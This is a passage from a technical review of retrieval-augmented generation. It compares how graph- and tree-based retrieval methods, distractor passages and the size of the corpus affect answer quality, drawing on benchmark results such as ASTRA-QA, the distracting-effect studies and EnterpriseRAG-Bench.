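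The links between similar phrases are an obvious route from one paper to another. In a test corpus of 11,656 passages, the graph had 107,448 triples and 145,990 of these links. HippoRAG partly compensates by dividing the weight of each starting phrase by the number of passages that contain it. If "language model" occurs in 10 passages of one paper and 2,000 passages of the pool, widening the search from that paper to the pool cuts the phrase's weight by a factor of 200 relative to a phrase found only in that paper. This adjustment applies only to the starting phrases, so the walk can still pass through common phrases later.

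*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Hierarchical Knowledge* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HiRAG, which adds layers to an entity graph. HiRAG groups similar entities and has a language model write more general "summary entities" above them, such as "data mining" above "big data" and "recommendation system". It then finds communities across all the layers. For each question, it retrieves the 20 most similar entities, reports on every community that contains any of them, and the shortest paths between important entities in those communities. This is meant to connect distant parts of the corpus, which are usually parts of the same paper in the narrow scope but can be different papers in the pool. If the 20 entities come from a dozen papers, the reports and paths will also come from a dozen papers.

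The remaining two methods are variations on the entity graph. ArchRAG groups entities into communities by both their links and the similarity of their descriptions, so its communities can also mix papers. KET-RAG saves money by having a language model build the graph from only a selection of important chunks, and it connects chunks through shared keywords. In a large corpus, the selection could leave out most of the paper that a question needs, and many papers share the same keywords.

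### Each method's scores

The table shows the scores that Wang and colleagues report, in percent, ordered by topic F1 in the pooled scope.

| Method | F1, narrow | F1, clustered | F1, pooled | Unsupported-topic rate, narrow | Clustered | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 64.0 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| HippoRAG | 61.7 | 56.9 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 45.8 | 35.1 |
| ArchRAG | 55.2 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 37.6 |
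| LightRAG, high | 54.0 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| LightRAG, hybrid | 40.7 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 19.5 | 26.7 | 34.9 |
| GraphRAG, local | 57.8 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| HiRAG | 68.9 | 45.2 | 35.7 | 29.2 | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| LightRAG, low | 55.0 | 36.7 | 33.9 | 20.7 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Basic RAG | 45.0 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 27.2 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| GraphRAG, global | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.8 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
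| KET-RAG | 32.7 | 27.8 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

HiRAG has the highest F1 in the narrow scope but ranks fifth in the clustered scope and seventh in the pool. A developer who chose it after testing on only the relevant documents would get an F1 16 points lower than RAPTOR's on the full pool. RAPTOR and HippoRAG stay in the top three in every scope. Their 0.9-point difference in the pool is well within the margin of error, so neither is clearly better there. LightRAG's high mode moves up from seventh to fourth, mainly because other methods lose more.

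In the pool, HiRAG's recall is only 27.8%, far below its precision of 67.0%. Summaries of the wrong paper cannot fully explain the low recall. They score roughly zero on both measures, so with precision at 67.0%, they can make up at most a third of the answers. Even then, the remaining answers would average only about 42% recall, compared with 67.5% in the narrow scope. HiRAG must therefore also have covered fewer topics in answers that were at least partly right.

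Global GraphRAG lost only 1.3 points, but it had the lowest score even in the narrow scope, where no other papers act as distractors. KET-RAG is unusual in losing far more in the second step (14.9 points) than in the first (4.9). In that second step, its precision fell from 51.6% to 22.1% and its recall from 20.4% to 10.1%. RAPTOR lost 10.7 points in the first step and 1.2 in the second, while HippoRAG's losses were about equal (4.8 and 5.7). HippoRAG's score might therefore keep falling in a corpus larger than the pool, though three sizes are too few to tell. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues say they have yet to show how well HippoRAG works on much larger corpora.

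### Why some methods lose more than others

The LightRAG results come closest to a controlled comparison, because the low and high modes search the same kind of graph with the same reader. In the narrow scope, the low mode scores 55.0 and the high mode 54.0. In the pool, the low mode loses 21.1 points and the high mode loses 8.0. The difference must come mostly from how they search, and matching relationships seems less affected by the wider corpus than matching entities.

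Local GraphRAG and HiRAG also start from the entities most similar to the question and collect what is connected to them. Local GraphRAG lost 19.5 points and HiRAG lost 33.2, possibly because a common entity gains connections from more papers as the corpus widens, while the room for results stays the same. HippoRAG starts from entities too but lost only 10.5 points, perhaps because it gives common phrases less weight and favours passages that several starting phrases lead to.

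Testing this would need an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect, at each of the three scopes, but the published ablations keep the corpus fixed. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues replaced HippoRAG's random walk with a simpler rule that scored the starting phrases and their direct neighbours. The share of supporting passages found in the top five results fell from 72.9% to 59.2%, averaged over three datasets. For the top two, including the neighbours was worse than using the starting phrases alone (42.2% against 50.7%). Removing the adjustment for common phrases lowered the top-five figure by only two points. These results suggest that collecting neighbours indiscriminately brings in unhelpful passages, and that the walk matters more than the adjustment for common phrases. The corpora had 6,000 to 12,000 passages, and the questions were factual.

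Huang and colleagues compared HiRAG with two reduced versions. A judge model preferred the full system to a version without the upper layers in 52% to 60% of cases, depending on the collection, and to a version without the connecting paths in 53% to 58%. Both parts seem to help a little, but they could still be harmful in a wider corpus. Running the reduced versions on ASTRA-QA's three scopes would settle this.

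RAPTOR and HippoRAG do much better than basic RAG in the pool, and it is unclear why. Most of their lead comes from single-paper summaries, where they average 65.2 and 66.9 across the three scopes and basic RAG does worst. They may be better at using a paper's title to find chunks that do not repeat it. In HippoRAG's graph, phrases from the opening passage can lead to the rest of the paper, and a RAPTOR summary can combine the opening with later material. Either mechanism would explain the gap, but a simpler fix, such as adding the title to every chunk, might work as well.

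LightRAG's hybrid mode combines both searches but scores about 14 points below either of them in the narrow scope. All the text there comes from the right documents, so distraction doesn't easily explain the gap. The combined prompt may have been too long or repetitive for the 8-billion-parameter reader. Hybrid mode loses only 2.3 points when the search widens to the pool, but that doesn't make it a good choice for a large corpus, because the high mode still scores 7.6 points higher there.

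### Covering more topics and adding wrong ones

Methods that cover more of the reference topics also tend to include more unsupported ones. In the pool, the correlation between recall and the unsupported-topic rate is 0.87 across the eleven configurations. Differences in answer length probably explain some of this correlation.

As the corpus widened, RAPTOR's recall fell from 63.5% to 50.8% and its unsupported-topic rate rose from 31.7% to 45.5%. Answer length does not explain these changes. For a question with 17 reference topics, RAPTOR's average scores imply an answer of about 15 topics in the narrow scope and 13 in the pool. The answers apparently became slightly shorter but more likely to include a topic that belongs to a different question.

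RAPTOR's rate may rise because its summaries mix sources. If a summary combines two papers, even a careful reader cannot tell which technique belongs to which. HippoRAG, which passes on original passages, had a rate of 35.1% in both the narrow scope and the pool. But in the clustered scope its rate was 45.8%, higher than RAPTOR's 37.6%, which this explanation does not predict. A direct test would be to build RAPTOR's tree separately for each document, so that no summary could mix sources, and see whether the rate still rises.

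Some of these changes may be due to chance. If 100 questions had a list of unsupported topics, the margin of error for a change between two scopes would be about 13 points. RAPTOR's rise of 13.8 points would barely exceed that margin, and HippoRAG's temporary rise of 10.7 points would fall within it.

Global GraphRAG has one of the lowest unsupported-topic rates in ASTRA-QA, more likely because its answers contain few specific topics than because it is cautious. Han and colleagues tested several methods on news questions that the corpus could not answer, where the correct response was that there was not enough information. Basic RAG gave this response to 96% of the questions, RAPTOR to 90%, local GraphRAG to 80% and global GraphRAG to only 19%.

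### What other comparisons found

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, global GraphRAG did best on abstract questions, usually followed by RAPTOR. They used 125 questions for each of five collections, with Llama 3 8B as the reader and GPT-4o choosing the better of two answers. On a collection about agriculture, global GraphRAG beat basic RAG in 62% of comparisons and RAPTOR in 84%. It was less dominant elsewhere. On a mixed collection, LightRAG's hybrid mode beat global GraphRAG 86% to 14%, and on news articles global GraphRAG won only 52% to 56% of comparisons with basic RAG, RAPTOR and LightRAG. The study shares two authors with ASTRA-QA, so the two are not fully independent.

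The disagreement with ASTRA-QA is more likely to come from the questions than from the scoring methods or the software. Zhou and colleagues asked about broad themes of a whole collection, for which most of the community reports may be useful. ASTRA-QA's questions are about particular papers or techniques, for which most reports in a large corpus are irrelevant. Wang and colleagues also ran pairwise comparisons, and in the narrow scope global GraphRAG beat RAPTOR for comprehensiveness only 3% to 4% of the time. They used Zhou and colleagues' software for both methods.

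Even for broad questions, the advantage of graph indexes may come more from processing the whole corpus than from the graph. Edge and colleagues compared global search with basic RAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, corpora of 1 million and 1.7 million tokens. Global search won 72% to 83% of the comparisons for comprehensiveness. They also tried the same procedure on the raw chunks, without a graph. Its answers averaged 31 to 33 factual claims, compared with 32 to 34 for the graph versions and 25 to 27 for basic RAG.

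Reading everything takes more tokens as the corpus grows. On 609 news articles, global GraphRAG used about 354,000 tokens per question, while basic RAG used about 1,700. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed a variant that first selects the reports and chunks most similar to the question. On the news articles, it used about 1% as many tokens as global GraphRAG and won 68% of the comparisons, although its answers were less diverse.

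Han and colleagues compared answers with human-written summaries using ROUGE-2, which measures shared pairs of words. Most of their questions were about specific characters or events. The system searches one story in SQuALITY and the whole collection of SQuALITY's stories in ODSum-story, so the two datasets roughly correspond to a narrow and a wide scope.

| Method | Search in one story | Search in all stories |
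|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| RAPTOR | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 10.2 | 9.8 |
| GraphRAG, local | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| GraphRAG, global | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Both kinds of GraphRAG search lost more than the other methods, much as local GraphRAG did in ASTRA-QA. But Han and colleagues did not design this comparison to test scope, and the questions may not match exactly. In a similar pair of datasets about meetings, by contrast, all the methods scored higher on the wider dataset, and local GraphRAG gained about as much as basic RAG.

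Unlike in ASTRA-QA, basic RAG is level with RAPTOR and HippoRAG 2 in both columns. The questions did not depend on finding a paper by its title, the task on which basic RAG does worst in ASTRA-QA. The embedding model may also matter. In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that RAPTOR, GraphRAG, LightRAG and the original HippoRAG all did worse than basic RAG with the strongest embedding model. This was true for simple factual questions, questions that combine several facts, and questions about long stories. They attribute RAPTOR's losses to noise from its summaries. Their new version, HippoRAG 2, ranks passages partly by their direct similarity to the question and uses a language model to discard irrelevant triples. It beat basic RAG by an average of seven points on questions that combine several facts. A better embedding model might therefore shrink the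 large lead that trees and graphs have over basic RAG in ASTRA-QA.

The language model that builds the index could have the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 both to build HiRAG's graph and to write the answers, and HiRAG beat local GraphRAG in 54% to 64% of comparisons on collections of up to 5.3 million tokens. Wang and colleagues used the much smaller Qwen3-8B for every method, and HiRAG scored slightly lower than local GraphRAG in ASTRA-QA's pool. Han and colleagues changed only the model that built local GraphRAG's index, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o. Accuracy on news questions rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, but the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly fell from 88.7% to 81.1%. A stronger model might improve these methods' coverage in a wide corpus but not make them less likely to add unsupported topics.

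## What irrelevant passages do to the model that writes the answer

To test the reader model on its own, researchers skip the search and choose the passages themselves. They change only the irrelevant passages, so any change in the answer comes from how the model handles them. Most of these experiments use short factual questions, because an answer of a few words is easy to mark right or wrong.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

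Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, test one irrelevant passage at a time. Their prompt contains a question, a passage that does not answer it, and an instruction to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. "NO-RESPONSE" is therefore always the correct output. The distracting effect of a passage p on a question q is the probability that the model outputs anything else:

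distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

A model may also ignore the instruction and answer from memory, which would raise the score of every passage for that question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question.

One study used 4,700 questions from four datasets, a corpus of Wikipedia passages, and seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Among passages that neither contained nor implied the correct answer, those that the retriever ranked higher were more distracting on average. Adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top positions even more distracting, because an irrelevant passage has to look a lot like an answer to rank high after both stages.

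A wider corpus could therefore make distractors more harmful as well as more numerous, because the retriever can fill the top ten with closer matches to the question. This is an inference from the effect of rank, since Amiraz and colleagues did not vary corpus size.

The same study also tested four kinds of irrelevant passage written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The kind that was most distracting on average gave a wrong answer in hedged wording, such as "may have been built". The least distracting kind discussed a related topic without offering an answer. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). Falcon-3-3B answered correctly when the prompt contained the correct passage and one about other Willie Nelson songs in films. When the second passage instead described *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, the model still gave that film as the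 answer.

The same passages tended to be more distracting for all seven models, but how distracting they were varied by model. The passage about the misconception scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

When the prompt also contained the correct passage, a hard distractor (one with a score above 0.8) lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 6 to 12 percentage points, from about 80%. A weak distractor (below 0.2) lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the improvement was small beyond 8 billion parameters. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 11.1 points for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 6.7 for the 8-billion model and 5.9 for the 70-billion model.

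### Can random text improve an answer?

An earlier study, *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), compared distractors with random passages. For each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, the model received the correct passage along with either high-ranking passages that lacked the answer or passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), in percent. The question always comes at the end of the prompt, so a correct passage in last place is right next to it.

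| Added passages | Distractors, correct passage last | Random, correct passage last | Random, correct passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 35.3 |

Adding a single distractor reduced Llama 2's accuracy by about a quarter, and adding 13 more made little difference. Distractors from a stronger retriever reduced accuracy slightly more, which fits the later finding about rank.

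The results for random passages attracted more attention. Adding one random passage lowered accuracy, but adding 14 raised it slightly above the starting level if the correct passage came last. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon only got worse. Cuconasu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which a retriever supplied the passages and the correct one might be missing. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Even strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text might keep a model's attention from becoming too concentrated, but they left a full explanation to later work.

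Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, extended the idea to seven types of noise. The table shows how accuracy changed when each of six types was added to the correct passage. It omits the seventh, a false assumption in the question, because that is not a property of the passages. With the correct passage alone, both models were about 86.5% accurate.

| Type of noise | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
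|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: false statements | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Supportive: on the topic, without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Orthographic: spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Semantic: off the topic | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Datatype: web links or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Illegal sentence: random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |

Wu and colleagues called the last three types beneficial. Their "supportive" noise is what most other studies call a distractor, and it did far less damage in their tests than in those by Cuconasu and colleagues. The difference may be due to their multiple-choice format, which offered the correct answer, two wrong ones and "Uncertain". A false passage could support one of the wrong options, but a passage that merely shared the topic might support none of them. Wu and colleagues also noticed that "beneficial" noise led to more standardised answer formats, which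 is another possible explanation for the gains.

### The replication

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments of Cuconasu and colleagues and at first got almost the same results. One distractor lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, and 14 random passages raised it to 58.7%.

The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no document contained one, and the software cut off every output after 15 tokens. The prompt also lacked the chat template, the formatting that chat models are trained on. Mazuryk and colleagues then changed these settings one after another, always with the correct passage next to the question. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

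| Settings | Llama 2, correct passage only | Llama 2, with 14 random passages | Llama 3, correct passage only | Llama 3, with 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| New instruction without "NO-RES" | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

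With the correct passage alone, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores where the answer should be. Adding random passages mostly stopped this. The model's accuracy in the first row more than quadrupled for that reason, not because random text helped it find the answer.

With the chat template, the models began their answers with phrases such as "The answer can be found in Document", and the 15-token limit cut them off before they reached the answer. After Mazuryk and colleagues raised the limit, Llama 2 still gained 14 points from random text. When it was given only the correct passage, just over half of its wrong outputs contained "NO-RES", sometimes next to an attempted answer. The gain disappeared once the instruction no longer offered "NO-RES" as an option.

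With the final settings, 14 random passages lowered the accuracy of all five models tested, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Three of them, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5, had shown no benefit from random text even with the original prompt. Under an alternative instruction that told the model what to say if it was unsure, Qwen2.5 gained about two points, Llama 2 lost five, and the other three lost 0.5 to 1.3.

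Mazuryk and colleagues also rule out model compression as the reason random passages can raise accuracy, but their figures only partly support this. At full precision, adding six random passages still raised MPT's accuracy from 17.5% to 28.1%, but adding 14 lowered Llama 2's from 60.9% to 53.6%.

The finding that distractors do harm has held up better than the finding that random text helps. The size of the harm is less certain, because Mazuryk and colleagues tested distractors only with the original settings, which may have exaggerated this effect too. The newer models that Amiraz and colleagues tested started from a much higher level and lost 6 to 12 points to a hard distractor, compared with almost 14 for Llama 2.

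No one has replicated the realistic test, with retrieved passages, under modern settings either. The closest evidence, from *URAG* (2026), suggests the opposite result. *URAG* added ten random documents to ten retrieved ones on three tasks. Accuracy fell sharply for most retrieval methods on two tasks and did not change on the third, which the model could already do well without retrieval.

Random text rarely ranks high enough to reach the prompt, so it matters less than distractors in deciding how widely to search.

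### Whole documents and more recent models

The passages in these tests are about 100 words long, but a system with a large context window may pass entire reports to the model. It is then hard to tell whether related documents do harm because of their subject or because they make the prompt longer. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects. It uses 270 questions about 85 documents and adds two or four related documents that do not contain the answer, or the same number of unrelated ones. The unrelated documents are the distractors for other questions, so both groups have the same origin and similar lengths (10 to 40 pages each). The table shows accuracy in percent, as judged by a language model.

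| Documents in the prompt | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 related | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 2 unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 4 related | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Source and 4 unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Adding four related documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points and grok-4.3's by 6.2 points, both statistically significant drops. Related documents also lowered gpt-5-mini's score by three to four points more than unrelated ones did, a difference that is significant when the two prompt sizes are combined. Gemini-3.5-flash lost at most two points and did slightly better with four related documents than with four unrelated ones.

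These effects are small, given that the prompts more than tripled in length. They may also slightly overstate the effect of the documents' subject, because the typical prompt with related documents was 6% to 11% longer than the one with unrelated documents. Luo and colleagues ran each test once and describe their results as directional. By the end of 2026, none of the three models was its developer's most capable, so distractors could affect the strongest models differently.

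Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, took the natural mixture of good and bad passages that a retriever returns from Wikipedia. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages. They measured how often

- the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it;
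- the answer with more passages was at least as good as with any smaller number;
- the answer stayed the same when the order of the passages changed (measured by the spread of the scores).

All the models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models had higher average accuracy with more passages, presumably because the additional passages contained more of the answers.

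High scores on these measures are easier to get than they look. An answer that is wrong without retrieval cannot get worse, so it always counts as robust on the first measure, and a model that got every question wrong without retrieval would score 100%. The losses are clearer among questions a model could answer correctly without retrieval. Mistral Large gave a worse answer with retrieval on about 14% of the questions, enough to bring its average below its score without retrieval. Adding more passages also made some answers worse while improving others, so the average can rise even when many answers get worse.

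### How a distractor changes the answer

A distractor can make a wrong answer more likely or weaken the model's support for the right one. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found both effects inside open models of about 7 billion parameters. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured how much a sentence placed before it changed the logit for "Berlin" as the next word. A logit is the raw score that the model turns into a probability.

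| Sentence placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

If the other words' scores stayed the same, a drop of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" would cut its odds to a third. Yet the sentence about computers has nothing to do with capitals, and the model's internal representation of "Germany" barely changed.

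Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. When the irrelevant sentence is added, these heads shift some of their attention from the question to that sentence. They then pass on words related to computers and contribute less support for "Berlin" from the question.

Blocking the connection from about ten such heads to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, averaged over four tasks. On the two tasks that resemble retrieval, it recovered 48.5% for HotpotQA, where the distractors were additional Wikipedia paragraphs, and 63.3% for medical questions with irrelevant abstracts. The models still benefited from useful context. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has shown that it works on much larger models.

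The sentence about France raised the score for "Berlin", probably because it served as an example of the task. A related passage is therefore not harmful in itself. The sentence that named another German capital was the most harmful, just as the most distracting passages in the study by Amiraz and colleagues offered a specific wrong answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in GPT-4o. The model's accuracy fell as decoys were added around a target fact, and a manual check of its errors showed it had picked the decoy values. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), replacing one passage with a contradictory one clearly lowered accuracy. Passages that denied the correct answer seemed to do less harm, possibly because they still contained the right name.

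### Training a reader to ignore distractors

Distractors do more harm when the search has missed the correct passage, because then nothing in the prompt contradicts them. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that adding documents without the answer lowered the model's factual scores by 30% to 40%, compared with giving it no documents. After the model was trained on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

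Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with different kinds of passages. The table shows its percentage accuracy on other questions from Natural Questions.

| Training passages | No correct passage in the prompt | Correct passage in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.8 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary search results | 21.0 | 62.4 |
| Hard distractors | 32.0 | 59.8 |

Training on hard distractors made the model much better at answering from memory when every passage was irrelevant. When the correct passage was there, the model did slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way, perhaps because it had learned to rely less on the passages.

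Prompting can have a similar drawback. Cao and colleagues had each model draft an answer from memory, then gave it the draft along with the retrieved passages. This made the answers more robust but could limit how much the models gained from retrieval. Another option is to filter the passages first, which improved answers in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) even when the distractors stated a plausible wrong answer.

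### Longer answers

A short answer has room for only one candidate, so a distractor that adds a wrong answer usually removes the right one, whereas an answer to an abstract question can contain both. Suppose an answer to the program-repair question has 12 topics, eight of which match the 17 in the reference, for an F1 of 55.2%. If a distractor adds one wrong topic, recall stays at 47.1% and F1 falls only to 53.3%. If the wrong topic replaces a correct one, F1 falls to 48.3%. On a factual question, replacing the correct answer with a wrong one could reduce the score from 100% to zero.

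The losses from short-answer tests therefore cannot be converted into losses of topic F1. An error may also be serious even when F1 falls only slightly, because a reader cannot tell which of the 13 topics is wrong. A separate unsupported-topic rate is useful for this reason.

Distractors are also harder to define. Amiraz and colleagues could remove every passage that contained the correct answer, because each answer was only a few words long. A passage on code translation might support one of the 17 topics and suggest two wrong ones. For a summary of a single paper, even an accurate passage from another paper is a distractor, and if the passage does not name its source, the reader may be unable to tell.

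Questions that combine several facts are closer to abstract questions than single-fact questions are. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), one distractor lowered answer quality by 13.5% on questions that needed three facts and by 14.4% on questions that needed four. A second distractor caused a sharper drop.

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tests long answers. Its benchmark contains simulated conversation histories between a user and an assistant, on subjects such as personal finance, fitness and company reports. The questions ask for summaries, analyses or plans that draw on several conversations. In one experiment, the model always received all the conversations it needed, plus up to 40 distractors, in shuffled order. Similar distractors shared vocabulary with the relevant conversations but served a different purpose, while unrelated ones came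 from other subjects.

Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer written from the relevant conversations alone. The table shows the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model writing the answer | 10 unrelated conversations | 10 similar conversations | 40 similar conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 |

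Adding ten similar conversations lowered the score by 8 to 19 points more than adding ten unrelated ones. Most of the drop came from the first few, as with Llama 2 and short answers. Qing and colleagues report that about two similar conversations were enough to reduce the score by a quarter.

That last figure is probably too high, because the starting score of 100 came from a light paraphrase of the reference answer rather than a new answer written without distractors. Two good plans for the same budget can differ in emphasis and organisation, so a new answer might well score below 100 even with a perfect prompt. The gap between similar and unrelated conversations does not have this problem, because the models wrote new answers in both cases.

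With 40 unrelated conversations, the scores fell to between 57 and 60. The two larger models did almost as badly with unrelated material as with similar material. In the short-answer tests by Mazuryk and colleagues, 14 random passages lowered scores by at most 2.6 points with the final settings. Irrelevant text may harm a synthesis more than a short answer, but whole conversations are also much longer than 100-word passages, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

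The judges combined missing content and unsupported claims into one score. The results show that distractors make long answers worse, but not whether they cause the model to leave out correct points or add wrong ones. ASTRA-QA measures the two separately, but the passages that reach the reader also change as its corpus widens. Giving a reader all the supporting passages for an ASTRA-QA question, then adding distractors a few at a time, would show how much of each type of error comes from the reader.

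## How systems compare from a thousand to half a million documents

ASTRA-QA's three scopes differ in both size and the kind of document they contain. Nested corpora can isolate the effect of size. Each larger corpus contains all of the smaller one, and the smallest holds every gold document. If the experimenter draws the added documents at random from one collection, each step adds more of the same mixture.

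Nesting also removes a source of luck. If the corpora of 10,000 and 20,000 documents were separate random samples, the smaller one might contain a very confusing document that the larger one lacks, and a system could then do better on the larger corpus by accident. With nested corpora, the confusing document would be in both.

### A simulated company archive

The most detailed of these experiments uses the documents of *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, a benchmark by Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026). Language models wrote its roughly 512,000 documents for a fictional technology company. About 275,000 are chat discussions and 120,000 are emails. The rest include support tickets, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. Some are in the wrong folder, and some are near copies of others with a few facts changed.

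By at least one measure, the documents in the archive are about as similar to one another as those in a real archive. The average cosine similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours is 0.83, the same as in a sample of the developers' own company data, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. The generated chats are less realistic in that they rarely go off topic.

The benchmark has 500 questions of ten types, and most are lookups. For 300 of the questions, a single document contains the answer, and 125 of those are deliberately worded differently from the document. Only 70 resemble abstract questions: 40 combine documents from one project, 20 ask for every relevant item, and 10 require synthesis across the archive.

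Each reference answer comes with a list of separate facts. A judge model first checks whether the system's answer agrees with the reference. If it does, the score is the share of the listed facts that the answer contains; otherwise, the score is zero. One serious error can therefore reduce an answer's score to zero, whereas in topic F1 it would lower the score by a few points.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, turned this archive into 28 nested corpora. The smallest has 1,144 documents. It contains all 722 gold documents and 326 "traps", which cover the same subject as a gold document but give the wrong version, date or decision. It also has 99 documents that resemble the unanswerable questions, and two overview pages. (Five documents fall into more than one group.) Each further corpus is about 25% larger than the last, up to 511,959 documents and 601 million tokens.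 The added documents follow one fixed random order that keeps the mix of sources roughly constant.

### Scores as the archive grows

All systems used the same reader, Qwen3.6-27B. The BM25 and dense systems gave it five chunks of up to 1,200 tokens. The "file agent" could list folders, search for an exact string, and read the first 8,000 characters of a file, but it had no index. It was limited to 80 model calls per question.

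The table shows the scores in percent at five of the sizes. A dash means there is no score. LinearRAG builds its graph with a small model that recognises names, while the other three graph systems use a large language model.

| System | 1,144 documents | 6,980 | 42,587 | 131,876 | 511,959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| File agent | 77.4 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 50.9 | 30.7 |
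| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 51.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 29.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 50.5 | 41.0 | – |
| LinearRAG | 46.2 | 38.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | – |
| GraphRAG, local | 45.9 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| LightRAG, hybrid | 48.0 | – | – | – | – |

BM25 lost 24.2 points over the whole range and dense retrieval lost 28.2, or about nine and eleven points for each tenfold increase in documents. Neither shows signs of levelling off. Crowding should produce a gradual decline like this when distractors outrank the relevant documents much more easily for some questions than for others.

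The file agent started slightly ahead of BM25 and was level with it at 6,980 documents, or 8.5 million tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues put the crossover at around 10 million tokens, which they describe as a rounded marker, not a fitted threshold. At 131,876 documents, the agent was still only 4.3 points behind. When the archive then grew almost fourfold, the agent lost 20.2 points and BM25 lost 4.7.

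The exact corpus size at which BM25 overtakes the agent is uncertain. On 150 questions in the smallest corpus, the margin of error for the gap between the two systems was about six points, which suggests a margin of roughly three points for all 500 questions. The agent's initial lead of 2.7 points and BM25's lead of 2.3 points at 42,587 documents could therefore both be chance, but the gap of 19.8 points in the full archive is too large to be chance.

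### Finding the first document

In the full archive, the file agent found at least one gold document for 39.0% of the questions in that sample, compared with 71.6% for BM25. The agent scored 85.9 on the questions where it found one, and BM25 scored 73.8 on the questions where it did. These two sets of questions differ, but the agent's weakness was clearly in finding documents rather than using them.

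The agent's search tool probably made this worse, because it returns at most 30 matching files and does not rank them by relevance. A word that occurs in one document in a thousand matches about one file in the smallest corpus and about 512 in the full archive, where the agent would see 6% of the matches. The agent also ran out of calls on 31% of questions in the full archive, up from 15% at 131,876 documents. Scores fell even on the questions it finished within the limit.

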